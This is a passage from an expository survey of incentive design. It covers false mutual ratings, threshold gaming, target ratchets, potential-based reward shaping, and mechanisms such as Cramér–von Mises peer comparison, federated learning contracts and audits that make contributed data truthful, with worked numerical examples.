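Separate agents can work together in the same way when the score depends on ratings from other agents, because a rater loses nothing by giving false praise. In the invented model with a = 0.1, two agents that rate each other highly for imaginary jobs can raise their scores from 0 to 0.9 in 22 rounds. Each false rating adds less than the one before, because the score can't exceed 1. If pay depended on the total number of good ratings, the gain from each false rating would never shrink. The designer could charge a fee for every rated job, but the first good rating is worth 0.66 of a round's pay to a newcomer. A fee high enough to stop all false ratings would therefore have to be at least that large, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

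Ratings can also be too high without an explicit agreement. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to post negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because users feared retaliation. After one sale went wrong by accident, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

### Timing results around a threshold

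Agents can manipulate even a record that contains only genuine results if their pay depends on reaching a threshold by a deadline. Suppose a salesperson sells eight units a month and gets a bonus for any month with at least ten. The salesperson can delay two of January's sales until February, record six and then ten, and earn a bonus without selling anything extra. A fixed commission per unit would pay the same with or without the delay.

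A threshold also affects how hard people work. Georgiadis points out that a salesperson has no reason to keep working hard after meeting a quarterly quota or falling too far behind to reach it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, identified conditions under which linear pay is the best possible scheme. In the simplest version of their model, an agent makes at most one sale per period. It sees all its past results before choosing its effort each period, and the designer pays it at the end. The best scheme is a base payment plus the same bonus for every sale, even though the designer could base pay on the whole sequence of sales in any way, such as with quotas or bonuses for streaks.

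The proof depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the agent's willingness to take a gamble doesn't depend on how much it has already earned. The agent and the designer therefore face the same problem in every period, whatever happened before, and the same bonus solves it each time. In a continuous version of the model, the agent's share of each extra unit of output is

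1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in its output, and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If rσ²c″ = 1, for example, the agent gets half. The share is smaller if the agent dislikes risk more or if luck affects the results more.

Thresholds perform much better when agents can't follow their own progress. Holmstrom describes economist James Mirrlees's example of an agent that chooses its effort once, after which its output varies around that level according to a normal distribution. The designer pays a fixed wage but punishes the agent severely if output is extremely low. Output that low is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so the designer rarely punishes an agent that worked hard. By lowering the threshold and making the punishment harsher, the designer can get arbitrarily close to the best outcome it could achieve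 if it saw effort directly. The scheme performs poorly if the agent can watch its output and adjust its effort.

Linear pay is static, since each sale earns the same amount whatever came before, so under these assumptions the designer gains nothing from history-dependent pay. The result doesn't apply when the order of events matters to the designer, as it did in the example of the robot paid only for deliveries by the right route. The result also depends on how the agent is paid and what it can control. In other models that Georgiadis reviews, the best contract rewards good work partly immediately and partly through higher pay later. A bonus for reaching a threshold can even be optimal if the agent controls both the average and the spread of its results.

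Evidence from firms supports the concern about deadlines. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer) found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the financial year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, beyond ordinary seasonal changes. Many industries charged lower prices towards the end of the year, but this explained only part of the pattern. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a business software company whose commission rates rose as salespeople sold more. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal was to their advantage, which cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

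### Badges on a question-and-answer site

Thresholds can influence people even when no money is at stake. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) studied the programming site Stack Overflow, which displays badges beside users' names. They examined one badge for casting 600 votes on questions and another for casting 300 votes on questions or answers. Users could see how many votes they still needed.

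The team lined up users' records by the day each user earned a badge and compared the 60 days before with the 60 days after. Voting that counted towards the badge rose substantially beforehand, then almost immediately fell back to near its usual level. Users close to the badge for question votes also cast fewer votes on answers. Their votes on questions were significantly more positive before the badge than after, so the badge may have changed how users voted as well as how often.

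Their model explains the acceleration by working backwards from the threshold. A user has a preferred mix of activities and dislikes departing from it. Once the user has the badge, they have no reason to do so. The incentive to vote is strongest just before the threshold, when one more vote earns the badge. It is weaker further away, because the user may leave the site before getting there.

In one simulation, users took 100 actions on average before leaving and would normally have cast only five votes. A badge for voting produced the most votes when users needed 75 to earn it. Two badges worked best when they had equal value and roughly even spacing. A series of such badges approximates linear pay, since each additional block of votes earns the same reward.

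Later work found that fewer people responded to badges than the averages suggested. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 6,916 users who earned the badge for 600 question votes between 2017 and 2019. About 20% voted much more as they approached the badge, and most of them then nearly stopped voting. More than 40% showed no response. In a separate survey of 70 active users, only 24% chose badges as a reason for contributing.

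Part of the apparent rise comes from aligning the records on the day of the award. Suppose a user ignores badges and casts ten votes on one day in ten, chosen at random. The user averages one vote a day, but must be active on the day of the award, so the graph shows ten votes on that day. If active days tend to come in runs, the days around it look busy too. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also found that the effect of badges depends on the type of user.

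### Holding back to keep targets low

Many organisations base the next target on the latest results, which gives agents a reason to hide what they can do. In a hypothetical example, an agent earns k for each unit it produces above its target. After each round, the target moves a fraction m of the way towards the agent's latest output.

One extra unit earns k now but raises all the later targets. The agent's future loss is k·gm/(1 − g(1 − m)), the same formula as for the future loss from a cheat. With m = 0.1 and g = 0.95, the agent loses about 0.66k later, so the extra unit is worth only about 0.34k. If the target moves all the way to the latest output (m = 1), the unit is worth 0.05k. An agent about to leave keeps the full k, so its incentive to work is strongest at the end, which is when rewards based on reputation give the weakest incentive to be honest.

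The designer could stop agents from holding back to keep their future targets low by fixing those targets in advance, but then it couldn't use what it learned about the agents' abilities. It could also base each agent's target on other agents' results, but Holmstrom warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. If everyone in the group holds back, everyone's target can stay low.

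People who set targets may have targets of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms. Managers who were close to their own quotas had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13% to 15% of such decisions.

### Bonuses that leave nothing to exploit

Suppose a designer pays an agent whenever its reputation score rises but takes nothing back when the score falls. The agent can then let its score drop and earn the bonus again by rebuilding it. Potential-based shaping, the general form of the bonus that Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave for finished tasks, prevents this by making the agent repay the bonus when it goes back. The designer gives every state s a number Φᵢ(s), the state's potential for agent i. When the game moves from s to s′, agent i receives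 a bonus of

γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

Without discounting, these bonuses add up to zero around any loop. With discounting, each potential appears twice in the agent's total with opposite signs. For a game with T steps, the total bonus is

Σ γᵗ[γΦᵢ(sₜ₊₁) − Φᵢ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦᵢ(s_T) − Φᵢ(s₀),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φᵢ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the game goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. The starting state is the same whatever the agents do, so every combination of strategies changes agent i's payoff by the same amount. An agent therefore gains by changing its strategy in the new game exactly when it would have gained in the old one, and the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

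*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* proves this state by state. It also proves that any other bonus based only on the two states would change the equilibrium of some game. Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through an extra state. If the direct route is better by 0.1 without bonuses, but the bonuses on the longer route total 0.2 more, the agent will choose the longer route.

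The short proof still works if the potential depends on time or on the whole history. The designer replaces Φᵢ(sₜ) with Φᵢ(hₜ), where hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, and the same terms cancel. A designer can therefore reward progress through a reward machine's stages without changing the equilibria. However, the designer must not revise a history's potential between the end of one step and the beginning of the next, because the old and new values wouldn't cancel.

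The discount factor in the bonus must also match the agent's own. If the agent discounts by g but the designer uses γ, an extra term remains, equal to (γ − g) times the discounted sum of the potentials the agent reaches. An agent less patient than the designer assumed therefore has an extra reason to seek states with high potential. The agent must also be unable to escape the deductions that offset its bonuses. If it can collect bonuses on the way to a high-potential state and then abandon its name, it avoids the final deduction and can once again gain by taking a new name.

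These bonuses are safe because they cancel over time, but for the same reason they can't change an equilibrium. If the designer in the invented reputation model paid agents only gs′ − s for changes in their scores, an agent that cheated would lose nothing in total, because it would earn back its loss as its score recovered. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a payment that makes cooperation worthwhile has to remain in the agent's total, so it can't come from bonuses that cancel.

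Shaping may still affect which of the existing equilibria learners reach. For a single agent using Q-learning, it has the same effect as changing its initial estimates of how valuable each state is. In a stag hunt where the hunters must first walk to a forest, higher potentials near the forest could encourage them to try hunting, though gathering would remain an equilibrium.

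## Testing whether contributed data is honest

Reputation scores and held-back pay work only if the designer can tell when an agent has cheated. That is hard when the agent's job is to supply data, because a designer who already knew the right answers wouldn't need to buy them. Often the best available evidence is other contributors' data. The schemes below test data from a single collection without using records of earlier rounds, though a designer who collects data repeatedly could record the results.

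### Two simple rules that fail

If a designer pays a fixed amount per record, contributors can invent records at no cost, or collect a few real ones and generate the rest from a model fitted to them. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that such fabrication can flood a platform with poor data and leave honest contributors worse off.

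Contributors could instead pool their data and all receive the resulting model. This is usual in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without handing over their raw data. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) shows that this arrangement encourages free riding. In its model, an agent's payoff is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of the records it collects. Suppose M records give an accuracy of 1 − 2/√M and each record costs 0.001. An agent working alone does best by collecting 100 records, which give an accuracy of 0.8 and cost 0.1 in total.

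If ten such agents each put 100 records into a pool, everyone gets an accuracy of 0.937. But an agent that stops collecting saves 0.1 in collection costs and loses only about 0.003 in accuracy. The agents therefore cut back until the pool holds 100 records, and the shared model is no better than one an agent could train alone. If their costs differ, only the agent with the lowest cost collects anything. A problem that is too expensive for any agent to solve alone also stays unsolved.

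Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributes. An agent that contributes no more than it would collect alone gets a model only as accurate as its own data would produce. Beyond that amount, each extra record earns slightly more accuracy than is needed to offset the cost of collecting it, until the agent has the full pooled model. In the example, each agent contributes about 261 records and the accuracy rises to 0.961. This benefits the people who use the model, but the agents gain almost nothing because their payoff stays at about 0.7, the same as when they worked alone.

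For problems that no agent could solve alone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because an empty pool offers no reward. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform could prevent this by committing some data of its own.

Their model treats all records as interchangeable. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) drops that assumption. In a version of its example, 98% of Alice's records are of type A, 98% of Bob's are of type B, and both people need a model that handles both types. One record from each gives them both types 96% of the time. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 160 records to be equally confident. That outcome is also an equilibrium, because Alice can't reach the same confidence with fewer records and Bob has no reason to contribute. In other cases, even the best equilibrium requires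 far more records than cooperation would, with no upper limit on the ratio.

Rewarding agents for contributing more data also gives them a reason to invent it. In Karimireddy and colleagues' scheme, the server counts records without checking them, so an agent could collect 100 records, invent 161 more, and have all 261 counted. If the platform shares raw data, the agent can delete the fake records from its own copy, while everyone else's copy still contains them.

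### Comparing contributors with each other

Peer comparison is a way to check data without knowing the truth. It works as follows:

1. Several contributors separately collect data from the same source.
2. The designer compares each submission with the data from everyone else.
3. Contributors whose data differs less from the others' earn more.
4. A contributor that expects the others to be honest therefore wants its submission to resemble honest data. Its own real records are its best guide to what honest data looks like.

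Suppose contributors' readings of a quantity have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100, and the designer compares the average of each contributor's batch. For two honest batches of 100 readings, the expected squared difference between the averages is 100/100 + 100/100 = 2. If one contributor takes only 4 readings and generates 96 more around their average, the expected squared difference is at least 100/4 + 100/100 = 26. The generated readings contain no new information about the true average, so they don't reduce the expected difference.

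An honest contributor with unusual data can look just as bad. If it draws its 100 readings from a group whose true average is 5 higher, the expected squared difference is 2 + 25 = 27. It would earn slightly less than the fabricator, although its data may be the most useful in the pool, just as a record of the rarer type is the most useful to Alice. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets a source declare beforehand that its data is noisier than the other sources' data or differs from theirs by a constant. This helps when the source knows about the difference, but an unexpected difference still looks like fraud, and a dishonest source could use the same declaration to excuse fake data.

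The fourth step also depends on the other contributors being honest. If all contributors agree to submit random numbers around 50, their batches will match as well as honest ones would, and nobody has to collect any data. Sim and colleagues argue that contributors are more likely to settle on honesty, because the truth is a natural thing to agree on without discussion. This argument is more convincing for strangers than for a few firms that talk regularly. Contributors that fake their data with the same language model might even produce matching batches without agreeing to.

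### The Cramér–von Mises mechanism

Comparing averages is crude, since the readings 0 and 100 have the same average as 50 and 50. The Cramér–von Mises statistic compares whole distributions. For a dataset X with n values and a dataset Y with m values, let F_X(t) and F_Y(t) be the shares of each dataset at or below t. The statistic is

nm/(n + m)² × Σ [F_X(z) − F_Y(z)]²,

where the sum runs over every value z in either dataset. Suppose a contributor submits X = {1, 3} and the others' data is Y = {2, 4}.

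| Value z | Share of X at or below z | Share of Y at or below z | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 0.5, and multiplying by 4/16 gives a statistic of 0.125. A submission of {7, 9} would give 0.375, the highest possible value for two datasets of this size.

Using such a statistic directly as a penalty can still reward fabrication. Suppose contributors toss copies of a biased coin, and everyone knows that such coins are usually not very lopsided (the chance of heads has a Beta(2, 2) prior). A contributor that tosses four heads in a row estimates the chance of heads at 75%, so it expects the others to report about 75% heads. Adding an invented tail lowers the share of heads in its own report from 100% to 80%, which is closer to what it expects from the others. In coin simulations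 by Clinton and colleagues, each of three standard comparisons, including the Cramér–von Mises statistic, rewarded at least one kind of padding.

Their mechanism removes the temptation by making this adjustment on the contributor's behalf:

1. It picks one record T at random from the others' data and sets the rest aside as Z.
2. It finds the share of Z at or below T.
3. It predicts that share from T, the prior and the contributor's submission, treating the submission as honest.
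4. The contributor's loss is the squared error of the prediction, which lies between 0 and 1.

On average, the squared error is smallest when the prediction uses the contributor's real data. The mechanism already adjusts the data it receives, so a contributor that adjusts its data first only causes it to be adjusted twice. More real records reduce the expected loss by improving the prediction, unless the extra records add no information. Honesty is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium, even against elaborate ways of fabricating data. The proof assumes that all records are independent draws from one distribution and that everyone knows the prior.

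For text and images, the mechanism uses a neural network to convert each record into several hundred numbers, then averages the losses across those numbers. Nobody can write down a realistic prior for such data, so Clinton and colleagues offer a second version that doesn't need one. It replaces the prediction with the share of the contributor's own records at or below T, sometimes after mixing in some of the other contributors' data.

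Honesty is then only approximately an equilibrium. With n records on the contributor's side of the comparison and z on the other, lying can reduce the expected loss by at most ¼(1/n + 1/z). This limit holds because an honest contributor's expected loss is no larger than that, and a loss can't fall below zero. The theorem therefore shows that honest contributors lose little, but it doesn't rule out a lie that removes most of that loss.

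Clinton and colleagues tested the second version on questions about Wikipedia articles. Each of 100 contributors had 500 real questions, and one added 500 more that it had generated with a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. Adding the generated questions raised that contributor's average loss from 0.0003 to 0.0011. In a test with 1,000 photographs of flowers, adding generated images raised the loss from 0.0002 to 0.0032. The standard methods used for comparison also penalised the generated data, so the argument for the new mechanism depends on the theory and the simpler simulations.

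The fakes were also fairly crude, since the contributor gave the model five real questions at a time and asked for five more in the same style. A stronger model might supply information about the data that the contributor couldn't get from its own records. That would violate the proof's assumption that a contributor knows only its records and the shared prior, and the fakes might then match the others' data as well as real records do.

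### Turning the loss into a reward

For contributors that already have data, Clinton and colleagues divide a budget into equal shares and pay each contributor its share times (1 − loss). At the losses in the text experiment, an honest contributor with a $1,000 share would receive $999.70, and the one that padded its data would receive $998.90. That 80-cent difference may be enough to stop someone from altering data they already have, but it wouldn't pay anyone to collect more.

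When collection is costly, the scheme scales the loss so that one more record earns what it costs to collect. Because payments can't be negative, the data must be worth far more than it costs. If the expected loss falls like 1/(6n), the hundredth record lowers it by about 1/60,000. The buyer's value for the data, divided by the number of contributors, must then be at least 60,000 times the cost of one record, or 600 times the cost of all 100. The contributors also receive nearly all of that value.

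The designer can also reward contributors with access to a random part of the others' data. The size of that part depends on the contributor's loss, scaled so that an honest contributor expects a value halfway between working alone and having everything the others submitted. If working alone is worth 0.6 and having everything is worth 0.9, an honest contributor gets 0.75 on average. A fabricator whose loss was 3.7 times as high, as in the text experiment, would get about 0.35 and would do better alone. Fabrication lowers the reward more here because the scheme measures each loss relative to the typical honest loss. However, if the loss is large enough, the formula gives the data a negative value, and the proof doesn't address this case.

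### Adding noise when data disagrees

An earlier mechanism also rewards agents with data, but lowers the data's quality instead of its quantity. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies agents that all want to estimate the average of a normal distribution. Each agent's penalty is its expected squared error plus its cost of collecting records. The table applies the paper's formulas to 25 agents, with a standard deviation of 10 and a cost of 0.01 per record.

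| Arrangement | Records per agent | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 100 | 50 |
| Simple pooling, with free riding | 4 on average | 26 |
| Their mechanism | 20 | about 18.5 |
| Full cooperation | 20 | 10 |

The mechanism gives each agent 20 of the others' records unchanged. To each of the remaining 460, it adds random noise with variance

α² × (average of the agent's submission − average of the 20 unchanged records)².

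In this example, α² is about 28. If the agent honestly submits 20 records, the expected squared difference is 10 and the noise has an average variance of about 283, compared with 100 for the records themselves. If it collects only 5, the average noise variance rises to about 709. Each agent learns how much noise the mechanism added, so it can give the noisy records less weight. Chen and colleagues choose α assuming that agents do this as well as possible. If they assumed weaker analysis, an agent could collect fewer records and make up for them by analyzing the data better.

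They prove that honest collection is a Nash equilibrium and that its total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. The penalty is above the minimum because the mechanism damages data even when everyone is honest, since two honest batches never agree exactly. In Karimireddy and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, every agent receives the full model in equilibrium. If agents must accept the mechanism's estimate instead of analysing the data themselves, a different version can bring the total penalty arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

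Some dishonest equilibria give the agents the same penalties as the honest one. For example, all the agents could add 7 to every record they submit and then subtract 7 from their final estimates. An outsider who used the pooled data would then get the wrong answer.

A platform could charge for results instead of adding noise. *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* (2025) considers agents that privately know the quality of their data. In the paper's best mechanism, an agent can buy the shared estimate only if the data quality it reports exceeds a personal threshold, and the price depends on how relevant the others' data is to that agent. Each agent then has more reason to improve its data when others improve theirs, which reduces free riding.

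### A market with buyers

The noise mechanism serves only agents that want the estimate themselves. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) adds buyers and a broker who must always pass on to contributors exactly what the buyers pay, whatever the data turn out to be. When contributors' data disagree, buyers pay less and the broker cuts the contributors' payments by the same total, instead of giving anyone deliberately damaged data.

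The broker uses only the two contributors with the lowest costs. The cheaper one collects all the records except one, which the other collects as a check. Suppose the first collects 100 records at a cost of 0.01 each, again with a standard deviation of 10. The formula then deducts the squared difference between the two contributors' averages from the first one's pay. If the first contributor collected only 10 records and padded them to 100 without changing their average, it would save 0.90 but raise its expected deduction by 9.

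A fixed payment covers the average deduction, and an honest contributor receives, on average, its costs plus a share of the profit. But a single record makes the check very noisy. In this example, the deduction averages 101 with a standard deviation of about 143, although all the records cost only 1 to collect. The contributor will sometimes owe the broker money, so the scheme suits only someone who doesn't mind large risks. If the second contributor also supplied 100 records, the standard deviation would fall to about 3, but collection would cost more.

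The scheme earns the broker almost the highest average profit possible. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where data is collected, at least two contributors collect it. The broker's profit must therefore be lower than it could be with honest contributors, by at least the difference between the two lowest costs per record. The scheme comes as close to this limit as the broker's method of setting prices allows.

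Honest collection can be an equilibrium, but they also prove that no mechanism in this setting can make it a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other contributors do. If nobody else collects real data, the broker has nothing to check a submission against, so a contributor can invent numbers and save the cost of collection without lowering its guaranteed pay.

### Fair rewards and duplicate records

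A designer with some real data of its own can avoid that limit. Sim and colleagues use such data to make rewards both truthful and fair. They start from data valuation, which scores datasets by how much they should help a model. Many existing scores rely on submissions being honest and increase when data is duplicated. One example is information gain, which measures how much a dataset reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. The computed gain is larger if a program treats three copies of a record as three independent measurements.

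Sim and colleagues instead keep a test set T hidden from the sources and give a dataset D the value

log p(T | D) − log p(T).

This measures how much more probable the test results become once the model has seen D. Duplicates make the model overconfident, which lowers the measure's expected value. The table shows the effect of duplicating one measurement of an unknown quantity. The test set is one further measurement, and the prior and the measurement error both have a variance of 1.

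| Submission | Information gain | Expected value on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| The record once | 0.35 | 0.144 |
| Three copies | 0.69 | 0.085 |

Another score, volume, depends on the spread of the inputs. Submitting every record k times multiplies the volume by k^(f/2), where f is the number of features. (Sim and colleagues give √k, which is correct only for a single feature.) Volume does not depend on the recorded outcomes, so a source could submit false outcomes without lowering its score.

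Scoring each dataset separately on the hidden test encourages honesty but can be unfair to a source with unique data. In one of Sim and colleagues' examples, the first source has 400 records, the second has 300 different ones, and the third has 250 copied from the first. The third source's data scores slightly higher on its own than the second's (0.135 against 0.131), although it adds less to the first source's data.

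The Shapley value corrects this by averaging what each source adds over all the orders in which the sources could join. The second source then receives 0.049 and the third 0.042. Direct peer comparison can be unfair too. One method rewards a source according to how much more probable its data makes the others' data. With two sources, this method always gives both the same reward, even if one has 400 records and the other 300. Their Shapley values would be 0.098 and 0.066.

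Honesty is still an equilibrium under Shapley values. A source's contribution to a group is the group's value with the source minus its value without it. The source can't affect the second term, and the first is highest on average when its data is honest, provided the others' data is too. This condition is needed because Shapley values, which divide the payment fairly, make each source's share depend on the others' data. If the designer paid each source only for its own score on the hidden test, honesty would be best whatever the others did.

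The hidden test also discourages sources from fabricating data together. The Shapley values add up to the value of all the data combined, which is highest on average when everyone is honest, so a group that agrees to lie has less to share. These results assume that all sources accept the same statistical model, that the test data fits it, and that nobody submits data under several names.

If the designer has no test data, Sim and colleagues set aside part of each source's submission as a test for the others. No source's reward depends on its own test portion, because the source could otherwise make its two portions match. Two equally useful sources may earn different amounts under this method. The method also loses its protection against coordinated lying, because the sources supply the tests.

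In experiments with three sources on tasks such as predicting heart disease and power-plant output, honest sources earned more on average than those that withheld half their data, tripled it, or added noise or false records. But when the researchers added enough noise to the test outcomes, sources that withheld data or submitted noisy data sometimes scored higher, because doing so made the model less confident. A cap on rewards also weakened the incentive to be honest. In one case, both the honest dataset and the tripled one reached the cap, so the source lost nothing by submitting duplicates.

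## Paying for honest data over repeated rounds

A test on a single batch of data can change only what the designer pays for that batch. If the contributor hopes to sell more data later, the designer can also threaten to stop buying, so a much weaker test may be enough to keep the contributor honest.

The following audit example is invented. An honest contributor earns a surplus of 0.5 in every round after its costs, and cheating earns it 1 more. The designer audits some of the work and dismisses the contributor permanently if it finds a cheat. With a discount factor of 0.95, being kept on after this round is worth

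0.5(0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 9.5.

If the designer catches a fraction q of cheats, cheating once costs the contributor 9.5q on average, so honesty is the better choice when q is at least 1/9.5, or about 10.5%. In a one-off deal, dismissal would deter nobody, and the designer would have to impose a fine of 9.5 for each cheat it caught to get the same effect.

| Change to the example | Value of being kept on | Share of cheats the designer must catch |
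|---|---|---|
| none | 9.5 | 10.5% |
| surplus of 0.25 | 4.75 | 21.1% |
| discount factor of 0.8 | 2 | 50% |
| discount factor of 0.6 | 0.75 | even 100% is too low |
| audits wrongly condemn 2% of honest work | 6.9 | 16.5% |
| audits wrongly condemn 5% of honest work | 4.9 | 25.5% |

Dismissal deters cheating only if the contributor has something to lose, so the designer has to pay the surplus. Wrong accusations weaken this deterrent by shortening an honest contributor's career, which makes that career less valuable, and by reducing how much cheating adds to the risk of dismissal.

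To deter contributors that are about to leave, the designer could ask for a refundable stake, but at the same audit rate the stake would have to be 10. The delay in getting the 10 back would cost the contributor 0.5 a round, its whole surplus. Numerai, a hedge fund that buys stock-market predictions, has had contributors stake its cryptocurrency and lose part of it when their predictions do badly. Numerai can check predictions against later market prices, a test most data buyers lack. Even so, no one could tell from payment records alone whether staking makes people more honest, because the records don't include how the same people would have behaved without it or which accounts share an owner.

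### Punishment by the other contributors

In cross-silo federated learning, organisations such as banks or hospitals train a shared model as partners, so there may be no employer who can dismiss any of them. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) models this as an infinitely repeated game in which the organisations punish each other by contributing less.

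In each round, organisation n chooses how many of its records, xₙ, to use for training. Apart from fixed charges, its cost is

ρₙ[1/√(GX) + 1/G] + Eₙxₙ,

where X is the total number of records that all of them use, G is the number of training iterations, ρₙ measures how much the organisation cares about accuracy, and Eₙ is its computing cost per record. Each organisation has a total X at which one more record would be worth exactly what it costs. If the others already supply that much, it contributes nothing. In the one-round equilibrium, the organisations with the highest ρₙ/Eₙ therefore use all their data, at most one uses part of it, and the rest free ride.

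In a simulation with 200 organisations, numbered from those that care least about accuracy to those that care most, the first 137 free ride and number 138 contributes in part. Number 138 values one more record at exactly the cost of providing it, while number 2 values it at only 1/69 of that cost. But if all the free riders from number 2 upwards add one record each, number 2 gets the benefit of 136 records for the cost of one, a benefit worth 136/69, or nearly twice, what it spends. Number 1 values a record at 1/138 of the cost, so even 137 records aren't quite worth the cost of one, and it is the only free rider left under the best cooperative plan.

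To enforce the plan, Zhang and colleagues use a version of grim trigger: after any shortfall, everyone returns to the one-round equilibrium for good. An organisation keeps to the plan if its discount factor is at least

(cost of cooperating − cost of cheating) / (cost under punishment − cost of cheating).

For number 2, this is about 0.5 when contributions are small. The simulations use 0.8. The threat is an equilibrium, but all the organisations would be better off forgiving the offender and starting again, so they may be tempted to do that.

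The largest increase in data, 82%, came with 181 organisations, whose total rose from 610,000 records to about 1.11 million. By the model's formula, this reduces the accuracy loss by only about 0.2%, because with 50 training iterations nearly all of the loss comes from the term 1/G, which more data doesn't change. The result is better evidence that repetition can spread the work than that it produces a better model.

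Zhang and colleagues also assume that the server can verify every contribution. The plan could still work if the server detected only some shortfalls. At a discount factor of 0.8, it would have to detect about a quarter of number 2's shortfalls. But the server would need a way to distinguish real records from invented ones, which their model doesn't provide.

### Choosing whom to hire again

A buyer with many contributors can give more work to those whose past data appears accurate, which is a milder threat than dismissal. *A Bandit Framework for Strategic Regression* (Liu and Chen, 2016) bases such a scheme on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly between options of unknown quality. The options here are workers who label data for a model that predicts a number. Workers who put in more effort produce less noisy labels, but the buyer sees neither their effort nor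 the true answers.

Every task pays e* + γ, where e* is the cost of the effort the buyer wants and γ is a small surplus. This pay doesn't depend on the label. The worker's record affects only who gets the next task:

1. For each worker, the buyer fits a model to everyone else's labels.
2. It scores each of the worker's past labels by a − b(prediction − label)², using that model's predictions, and averages the scores. This is a form of peer comparison.
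3. It adds c√(log t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of tasks the worker has done, so that workers with short records still get a chance.
4. It gives a task to everyone whose total is close enough to the highest. The permitted gap shrinks over time.

A worker who shirks saves effort now but loses the surplus on later tasks. Liu and Chen prove that over T rounds, no worker can gain more than order √(log T / T) per round by departing from the target effort. Without the constant factor, this bound is about 0.21 for 100 rounds and 0.03 for 10,000. The theorem therefore rules out large per-round gains from shirking over many rounds, but not small ones. They doubt that anyone can prove a much stronger result, because one bad label hardly changes a long average.

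Because the scheme ranks workers against each other, it has a second equilibrium in which everyone shirks equally, all the scores fall together, and everyone keeps getting work. Liu and Chen address this by changing how tasks are assigned. When several workers qualify, each gets a task only with some probability below 1, while a worker who qualifies alone always gets one. Anyone in a group of shirkers can then get more tasks by working harder.

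When workers differ in skill, the buyer should aim to keep only the best two. The best worker only has to match the second best's accuracy, so it can make less effort for the same pay. Without the second worker, it could make even less effort. The other workers gradually lose work, which may be a mistake if they hold a rarer kind of data.

Publishing the scores can also reveal information about the labels. A private version of the scheme adds noise to limit this, but its bound on the gain from shirking is of order log⁶T/√T. Ignoring the constant factor, this stays above 1 until about 10²⁰ rounds, so the bound is too weak to be useful for any real job.

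Other work on bandits covers different kinds of misreporting. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) uses a bonus scheme to make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, a stronger guarantee than Liu and Chen's. *COBRA* (2025) addresses agents that may misreport their own features over repeated interactions.

### Limiting the pattern of reports

A designer who knows what pattern a long series of reports should follow can restrict the reports to that pattern without checking any individual report.

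*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) introduces the idea with voting. Two people have to make many separate decisions together, and each cares strongly about half of them. If they had only one decision to make, both would claim to care strongly about it. But if each may make that claim for only half the decisions, using it on a minor one leaves one fewer claim for those that matter to them. They do best by being as truthful as the limit allows, even without payments.

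Data labels can work the same way. In an invented example, a supplier has 100 batches of data and knows which are faulty. The buyer knows only that about 30% are faulty, and it reviews every batch the supplier labels as faulty. A review costs the supplier 1 for a faulty batch and 3 for a clean one, because it delays a good sale. With no required number of faulty labels, the supplier labels everything clean to avoid reviews. If it must label exactly 30 batches faulty, it picks the ones that really are faulty, because reviews of those cost it less.

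The true number of faulty batches will rarely be exactly 30. If 36 are faulty, the supplier has to report six of them as clean. On average, the quota forces about 3.6 false labels in 100 batches and about 37 in 10,000, so the share falls from 3.6% to 0.37%.

With three or more labels, a supplier may lie more often than the quota requires. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives an example in which the true labels are A, A and B, but the supplier must report each of A, B and C once. Reporting A, C, B takes one lie. But if calling the second item C would leave the supplier much worse off, it prefers A, B, C, which takes two. With m labels, the number of lies can be up to m − 1 times the minimum. The original paper's bound is right for two labels and too low for more, although the share of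 lies still shrinks to zero as the series grows.

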